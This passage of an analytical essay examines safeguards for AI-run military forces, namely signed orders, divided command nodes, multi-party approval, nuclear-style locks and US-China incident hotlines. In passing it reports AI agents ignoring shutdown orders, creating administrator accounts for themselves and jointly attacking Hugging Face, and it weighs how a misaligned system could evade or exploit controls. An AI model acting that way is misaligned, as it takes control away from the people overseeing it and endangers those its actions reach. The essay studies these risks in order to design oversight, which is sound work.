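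Soldiers have stopped coups by refusing to take part. In April 1961 four French generals seized Algiers to keep President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle appealed to the troops by radio, many conscripts refused to follow the generals, and the revolt collapsed within days. At the time, France was about to test a nuclear device in the Sahara and, by some accounts, hurried the test to keep the device from the plotters. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that autonomous weapons could obey one person or a small group, who would then not need willing soldiers.

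The freedom to disobey that let French conscripts refuse to join a coup also let Itagaki and Ishiwara start a war at Mukden. Perfectly obedient machines would do neither. Torges assumes perfect obedience for the sake of argument, but current models sometimes ignore orders to stop. Such failures don't protect against a coup, because a machine that ignores 1 percent of its orders at random will still carry out 99 percent of the unlawful ones.

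### Integrity of command

Torges draws three kinds of safeguard from nuclear practice. One of these, integrity of command, means a force acts only on genuine orders. A commander signs each order with a secret key, and the weapon checks the signature before acting. If the signature also covers the time and a serial number, an enemy can't record an attack order and resend it later.

This works well against a hacker who sends forged orders. It fails if the hacker takes over a machine that already holds a valid key, because the force will accept that machine's orders as genuine.

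A signature check can stop a misaligned drone from firing on its own only if the check runs outside the drone's AI model. In the shutdown tests described earlier, some models verified an order to stop and then ignored it. Shanahan expects that enforcing prohibitions on AI agents will be far harder than directing them to act.

Nuclear engineers have built a check into the hardware of modern American warheads, a switch that opens only when it receives a unique signal of human intent. The weapon cannot store that signal, so a person has to enter it, and any other pattern locks the switch. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for operational safeguards to make human authority over nuclear launches meaningful, and this switch is a good example.

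A drone could have a simple circuit between its computer and its warhead that stays locked until it receives a signed code the model cannot produce. The model could still crash the drone into something. The keys used to sign the codes would have to be out of reach of any model, since the agents in the July attack created administrator accounts for themselves.

Verifying orders doesn't help when the misaligned system is the one giving them. If an AI headquarters has authority over 200 drones, every drone will verify its orders and obey them. Torges counts integrity of command as protection against misaligned systems, but it protects only against those without valid keys.

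An unlawful order from the top also passes authentication. A president who ordered drones to surround the legislature would have the right key, and authentication would make the drones more certain to obey.

### Containment

Containment means limiting how much of the force any one node can reach and avoiding a weakness that all the nodes share. Suppose a country has 1,000 armed drones. If one node directs 600 of them and four others direct 100 each, a hacker who took over the largest node would have 600 drones against 400 loyal ones. If ten nodes direct 100 each, a hacker who took over one would have 100 against 900 and would need five more nodes for a majority.

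Suppose also that a hacker has a 2 percent chance of taking over any given node in a year, independently of the others. On average, the country loses control of 20 drones a year in either arrangement. With ten nodes, the chance of losing some drones in a year rises from about 10 percent to about 18 percent, because there are more nodes to attack. But the chance of losing a majority falls from 2 percent to about one in 80 million.

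That protection disappears if all ten nodes run the same model and a fault in it makes them all attack. If the chance of such a fault is 1 percent a year, the chance of losing a majority is also about 1 percent, and all 1,000 drones would be lost.

| Arrangement | Most drones lost to one hacked node | Most drones lost to one faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| One node directs 600, four direct 100 each; one model | 600 | 1,000 |
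| Ten nodes direct 100 each; one model | 100 | 1,000 |
| Ten nodes direct 100 each; five models, two nodes per model | 100 | 200 |

The last row optimistically assumes that the five models do not share faults, but models from different developers often make the same mistakes. A military may also find it simpler to standardize on one model. Kane and Chaudhry report, for instance, that Central Command used Claude for targeting in Iran. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that relying on shared models also makes commanders' thinking less varied, so they are less likely to notice what the models miss.

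Software updates can undo the division too. If all ten nodes accept updates from one server, whoever controls that server can reach all 1,000 drones without hacking any node. The military could update one node at a time, several days apart, but then it couldn't repair identical copies as quickly.

Containment limits what a rogue commander in charge of one node can do. It gives little protection against an unlawful order from a leader with authority over all ten nodes, who can send the order to each of them.

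Dividing a force also makes it harder to coordinate. A raid by 300 drones would need three nodes to work together, and two of them might attack the same target and miss another. An article in War on the Rocks argues that military AI agents need common standards so that they can share data and solve problems together. But the links they use to share data can also spread a hack or a bad idea, as the message board did among the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

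Armies have their own reasons to accept some of this disadvantage. Breaking Defense (2024) quotes an American general who called Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts", because drones and precision weapons make large headquarters easy targets. Commanders who spread out their headquarters to survive missiles could also limit the reach of each AI node.

### Soundness of command

Checking soundness of command means asking whether the force should carry out a genuine order. A state can require more than one party to approve the use of force, or let those lower in the chain of command refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

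A second approver slows things down and may be out of reach when needed. How much this matters depends on the voting rule. Suppose each approver has a 95 percent chance of being reachable in time and approving a proper order, and a 5 percent chance of approving an improper one. If the approvers act independently, the results are:

| Approvals required | Proper orders that get through | Improper orders that get through |
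|---|---|---|
| One approver | 95% | 5% |
| Both of two | 90% | 0.25% |
| Either of two | 99.75% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three | 99.3% | 0.7% |

Requiring both of two approvers to agree lets through far fewer improper orders but blocks about one proper order in ten. Requiring any two of three lets through fewer improper orders and blocks fewer proper ones than a single approver does. America's Minuteman missiles use a similar rule. A squadron has five control centers, and a launch normally requires commands from two of them. But finding and briefing extra approvers takes time, and a crew facing an incoming missile may have only seconds.

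A hacker who steals one approver's key still has to steal a second key or persuade its holder. Against a misaligned system, extra approvers help only if some of their information comes from outside that system. If they all read the same AI summary, their errors will be correlated and each additional approver will add less protection.

Soundness of command is the only one of Torges's safeguards that can stop an unlawful order from the top, but American nuclear practice is a poor model for it. The Pentagon's 2024 rules make the president the "sole authority" for using nuclear weapons, so the two-person rule binds everyone except the person who decides. The remaining protection is that people may refuse the order. In 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency was collapsing, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him or the secretary of state before carrying out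 unusual orders from the White House. He probably lacked the authority to do this, but human commanders could choose to listen to him, unlike a drone that checks only signatures.

Engineers could build some refusals into the machines, such as a separate circuit that keeps drones from arming over their own capital without a second code held by the legislature. A fixed boundary is easier to test than a model's legal judgment, and the restraint some models showed in nuclear games changed with the language of the prompt. But the lock would make it harder to use those drones to defend the capital, and an enemy could exploit that. Broader grounds for refusal would give a misaligned system more excuses to disobey.

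Commanders have resisted even the locks that protect their own leaders' control. The American military accepted permissive action links (PALs) partly because it could spread locked weapons among more bases without losing control of them. In 1981, about half of its nuclear weapons in Europe still had only mechanical combination locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that the Air Force had set the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Bellovin (2004) pointed out in *The secret code is 00000000* that the locks Blair described were a different kind of use control from PALs.

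Torges expects leaders to resist soundness of command even more, because it constrains them and usually needs their consent. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* says that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can authorize a nuclear launch. A leader in that position has strong reasons to want authenticated orders and divided forces, but little reason to want a rule requiring a second person's approval.

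A state that adopts only the safeguards its leader likes could make a coup from the top easier. Authentication makes the machines obey the keyholder, and containment keeps any one subordinate from gathering enough of them to resist. Forethought warns that a head of state might push for military AI that puts their commands first despite legal limits. Giving another institution part of the key would help, but that institution could then block a necessary defense.

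### Why locks are harder to use every day

Nuclear locks protect a few thousand weapons, none used in war since 1945, whereas American forces struck hundreds of targets a day in Iran. The Pentagon's general AI service, GenAI.mil, has 1.5 million users, according to Nichols. The armed forces could not screen and pair that many people the way they screen and pair the crews who handle nuclear weapons.

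Even a reliable check will fail regularly if it is used often enough. A check that fails once in 100,000 uses would be excellent for a weapon that someone unlocks once a year. If Maven processed 5,000 targets a day and each had to pass that check, it would fail about once every 20 days.

People may also get worse at checking an AI system the longer they do it. *From Reliability to Fit* cites research suggesting that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because the people monitoring it stop paying attention. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes approving a thousand recommendations a day as rubber-stamping.

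Armed forces could instead lock missions rather than individual shots. An officer might issue a code that lets a group of drones attack at most 20 targets in one area within two hours. At the rate of the first day in Iran, the officer would have to approve a new mission about every half hour instead of a new target every 86 seconds. Nuclear warheads are a precedent, since one of their switches opens only after the warhead has followed the expected flight path.

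A misaligned system could still choose the wrong targets within the approved area. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that in high-stakes settings people exercise control mainly when they design a system, not at the moment of decision. Relying on design is sensible for preventing ordinary errors, but the designers of a misaligned system have already failed to give it the right aim, perhaps without noticing.

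Launch locks also do nothing once a weapon is in the air without a link to its operators. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, by drones that their operators could no longer control. The drones used AI to find fuel canisters near a petrol station. One miscalculated its path and exploded near three civilians running for shelter, killing all of them. A PAL would not have saved them, because the Russian operators had meant to launch the drone.

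## Hotlines, incident agreements and notification between rivals

An owner who loses control of a weapon can still warn the people it is heading for. Washington and Moscow had no quick way to do this during the Cuban missile crisis, when Khrushchev's letter of October 26, 1962 took almost 12 hours to reach Kennedy in full. Over the next ten years they set up a hotline and signed two agreements on dangerous incidents. All three relied on people who could control their own forces and knew what those forces were doing.

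### The hotline of 1963

The hotline gave the two leaders a direct link for use in a "time of emergency". According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, it ran over transatlantic cable and radio telegraph circuits, and a 1971 update added satellites. Each government had to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but neither had to send any. The line carried text rather than speech, and each side wrote in its own language and left the translation to the other. This gave leaders time to think and an exact record of the messages they received.

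Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* dates the hotline's first use to the Six-Day War of 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson sent carrier aircraft toward it. He used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going only to investigate, so Soviet leaders did not have to guess their purpose from radar. Russia Matters also reports that President Barack Obama used the line in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against disrupting the American election, although according to some accounts that message went through a separate center for nuclear notifications.

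Johnson knew where his aircraft were going and why. A hotline would have helped less on October 27, 1962, because the report on the U-2 took about 16 hours to reach Khrushchev, who until then could have told Kennedy very little about it.

### The accidents agreement of 1971

The 1971 agreement dealt directly with unauthorized attacks. American and Soviet diplomats negotiated it alongside the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The text, in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, obliges each side to:

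- maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons, and improve them as it sees fit;
- notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war, and make every effort to disable or destroy the weapon;
- notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, where this could lead to war;
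- announce missile launches in advance if they will leave its territory in the other's direction;
- act in other unexplained nuclear incidents so that the other is less likely to misread it.

Urgent messages were to go over the hotline. A further understanding in June 1985 dealt with nuclear incidents involving terrorists, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*.

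Neither government is publicly known to have reported an unauthorized launch, and there may have been none to report. Both have a poorer record on their duty to report false alarms. In November 1979, American computers displayed data from a training exercise as a Soviet missile attack. The press reported the error, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Jimmy Carter. Moscow kept Petrov's false alarm of 1983 secret until the 1990s. Each government could argue that it had settled the matter before there was any risk of war, and a government whose AI had nearly attacked someone could make the same argument.

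### The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972

American and Soviet warships had harassed each other for years, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet ships in two days. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement covered ships and aircraft that met on or above the high seas. Crews had to stay well clear of the other side's formations, follow the international rules for avoiding collisions and signal what they meant to do. They could not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side in mock attacks, or shine searchlights at a ship's bridge. Governments were to announce dangerous exercises, usually three to five days ahead. After a collision the navies exchanged information through their attachés, and their officers met every year to review complaints.

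Incidents continued, but by most accounts the serious ones became less common. The agreement had no inspectors and set no minimum distance, so captains had to judge what "well clear" meant. They also had a strong reason to avoid collisions because they were on board and would be in danger themselves.

### What changes when the forces run on AI

Rivals can notify each other only of what they have found out. A hotline to Hugging Face would not have helped OpenAI during the nine days before it knew its own agents were the attackers.

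Ignorance does more harm when attacks are fast. In 16 hours, a force attacking at the rate of the first day in Iran would hit about 670 targets. Even a prompt message may not reach the part of the rival's force that needs it. In January 1995 Russian radars picked up a scientific rocket launched from Norway, and officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. An automated defense could likewise keep returning fire after the rival's leaders had read and believed a notification, unless someone changed its orders.

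Incidents at sea mostly involved two crews in sight of each other, and the 1971 agreement sets out what a state should do about one stray weapon. A fault in a shared model, however, could cause attacks in several places at once. Malware could also spread, as NotPetya did, through countries that have no hotline to the state that released it.

The 1971 agreement also assumed that a state could find its weapon and try to disable it. A government that is still finding running copies of its system, as OpenAI was in July, should report what it has confirmed, such as having cut the power at two launch sites. It should avoid promising that the attacks are over. If another attack followed such a promise, the rival would conclude that the government was lying or had lost control, and either conclusion could make it less willing to wait.

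### Rules for autonomous ships and aircraft

In a 2021 report for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on autonomous incidents, modeled on the Incidents at Sea agreement. They worried that combat might outpace human control, a point that some Chinese scholars call a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call "hyperwar". Under their proposal, states would agree on rules of behavior for autonomous military systems, especially at sea and in the air, and on a way to consult each other when something went wrong. They also discussed marking autonomous systems and keeping them out of certain areas.

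Machines may follow such rules better than officers do. Engineers would have to turn "well clear" into a number, say 500 meters, but every copy of the software could then keep that distance, and testers could check this before the ships sailed. Nobody could be sure that a bored officer would do the same. But a rival who knew the number could exploit it, for example by repeatedly sending a few fishing boats within 500 meters of an autonomous warship to herd it out of a strait.

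Marking autonomous vessels would help a captain who needs to know whether anyone is aboard the vessel ahead to read his signals. A colored light or a radio signal would be a cheap way to do it. But operators can switch a drone from remote control to autonomy without changing its appearance, so the mark would be reliable only if they were honest. It would also show an enemy which vessels were likely to be vulnerable to tricks that work on software.

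Agreed areas are easier to police, provided the ban covers all uncrewed craft and not only autonomous ones, because any drone inside would then be a breach, whatever software it ran. The area would also give military staffs more time to stop an attack. A drone flying at 200 kilometers an hour needs 15 minutes to cross a 50-kilometer zone, so a staff that needed half an hour would want a zone 100 kilometers wide. Both sides would have to give up their surveillance drones there, which is probably the main reason they would refuse.

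### The Brookings proposals of September 2026

Newer proposals come from an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University each set out what the two governments should do. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported the proposals.

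Sisson would give only humans the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on a rival country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, because the victim might be unable to tell whether the attack was ordered or caused by a malfunction. Jiang would bar AI from deciding independently to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and would also protect infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wants a military hotline for AI incidents, which a government could use to tell its rival that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

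A misaligned system might ignore any of these limits, but they could still change what governments build. A military that had accepted them would have less reason to give an AI agent access to its rival's nuclear networks.

Jiang's request for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" may matter more than it seems, because without one a government could claim that a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on a target is exercising control. Experts in the dialogue have already done some of the groundwork. In Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, American experts explained to Chinese readers what they meant by their terms, and Chinese experts wrote a parallel glossary. Neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals.

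### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement, not a treaty, and it neither defined control nor included a way to verify it. It covers only the decision, so a leader who launched nuclear missiles because an AI system had falsely reported an attack would have complied with it. Stokes (2025), in Breaking Defense, noted that France and Britain had made similar statements and that the United States and China still had to work out implementation and verification.

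The 2024 statement seems to stand. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, sees an echo of it in the line "AI must be kept under human control" from the Chinese summary of Xi's September 2026 visit to Washington. At that meeting, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

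The two governments use different names for what the channel covers. In the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), China refers to "AI incidents" and the United States to "SI incidents", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. Most researchers use superintelligence to mean AI far more capable than any human. An American duty officer who took the word literally might not report a runaway drone with ordinary image recognition.

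Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is far broader and much vaguer than the 2024 statement. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work.

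Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the incident channel, which incidents they would report or what would happen after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who argues that without shared criteria one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. The threshold for reporting is hard to set. If a military reported every unsanctioned action by an AI agent, its rival might get dozens of messages a day and stop reading them, but a warning sent only after an attack had killed someone would come too late to protect the first victims.

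### Writing the message

Suppose a state's coastal drones start attacking a rival's ships at 2:00 a.m. The staff notice at 2:02, but cannot establish until 2:17 that nobody ordered the attack. At 42 targets an hour, the drones will have hit about 12 by then. If the state messaged the rival at 2:05, after three or four hits, it would have to say that it was still investigating, but the message would give the rival a reason to wait.

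The most urgent facts to share are those that save lives, followed by those that stop the rival from misreading what it sees next, while the cause can be explained later.

| Time | What the state tells its rival | What the rival gains | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:05 | Our drones are attacking your ships. We know of no order and are investigating | A reason to hold its fire against other targets | The state may have lost control of part of its force |
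| 2:07 | Their type, number and course. Shoot them down | Better protection for its crews | How to find and destroy that type of drone |
| 2:10 | Our fighters are taking off to intercept them | An explanation for aircraft on its radar | Little |
| 2:20 | Nobody ordered this. These units have halted and these are not responding | An idea of how much danger remains | Where the state is now undefended |
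| 2:30 | What we still do not know, and when we will write again | A reason to keep waiting | How little the state understands its own system |
| Days later | The model, the fault and what set it off | A way to check the explanation | How to set it off again, and who else uses the model |

Telling the rival to shoot the drones down is useful even if the rival doubts everything else, because it can act on that at once. The message about fighters serves the same purpose as Johnson's in 1967.

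The hardest fact for a state to disclose is which of its units have halted. Suppose that leaving this out carries a 20 percent chance of retaliation and a 1 percent chance that the rival exploits the gap in the state's defenses. If including it changes those figures to 12 and 4 percent, the combined risk falls from 21 to 16 percent, and the state should include it. Leaving it out would be safer if the rival were already looking for a chance to attack. Even then, secrecy protects the state less than it appears to, since the rival can often see a stand-down for itself.

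If other units run the same model, the state should disclose this only when it can also say it has halted them, because disclosing it earlier could invite a strike on those units. The state should keep what triggers the fault secret until engineers have fixed it.

Officials could write most of this in peacetime and leave blanks for the details. They should also keep the hotline separate from any network the AI can reach, because a misaligned system with access to the line could delay the warning or send a reassuring message of its own.

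### When nobody answers

Skeptics doubt that China would answer a hotline call. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, the US ambassador could not reach Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused calls about the Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Some Chinese officers object to hotlines in principle, comparing them to seat belts that encourage a reckless driver, in this case the US Navy, to speed.

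A warning can be useful even if nobody replies. The 1971 agreement requires a state only to notify its rival, whose officers can act on a warning about a drone's course without answering it. In 2023, Washington was also calling to ask about China's balloon, which Beijing had little wish to discuss. By contrast, a government that has lost control of its weapons and fears retaliation wants its rival to hear from it.

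Freeman's point is therefore most worrying when the system that has failed is China's own. A Chinese officer who noticed the attack at 2:02 might wait days for permission to report it. Johnston also found that China's institutions for making decisions in a crisis were relatively underdeveloped, although that was in 2016. Leaders could avoid the delay by authorizing duty officers in advance to send the first two messages. The idea has had supporters in China, where some specialists told Johnston that joint risk-reduction centers and direct links between military operations departments could help prevent crises.

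The usual model for such a center is the pair that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, which still handle notifications around the clock. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, thinks an AI channel could follow this model if Washington and Beijing avoid its limitations. Routine traffic would give the staff on both sides practice before they had anything alarming to send. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly argue for talking regularly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) credits the Biden administration with restoring strategic communications and military contacts with China in the second half of its term, which suggests that refusals to talk need not last.

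### Limits that nobody can inspect

The other objection is that a state cannot verify limits on its rival's software. Arms inspectors rely on things they can measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked alike, the SS-20 and the SS-25. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No instrument can yet distinguish a banned neural network from a permitted one. Research into the inner workings of models has not produced evidence that experts everywhere would accept, and an owner could in any case change the software after the inspectors left.

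This objection is strong against treaties that limit what a model can do, but much weaker against notification and rules of conduct. Lonergan classes the new US-Chinese arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and nonbinding and are not presented as restraining either side's AI. The Incidents at Sea agreement worked without inspectors because a captain could see whether a gun was pointing at him. A rival can see a drone in a forbidden area just as easily, but it cannot see who or what chose the target of a cyberattack, so Sisson's and Jiang's limits on cyberattacks would depend much more on trust.

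Outsiders cannot verify human control of nuclear weapons either, but leaders have reason to keep it, because handing the launch decision to a machine would mean giving up a great deal of their own power. Commanders at lower levels are more tempted to leave people out of air defense and cyber operations, where doing so gains speed. The 2024 statement does not cover those systems. The Shenzhen understanding might, but no one has yet written down what it means.
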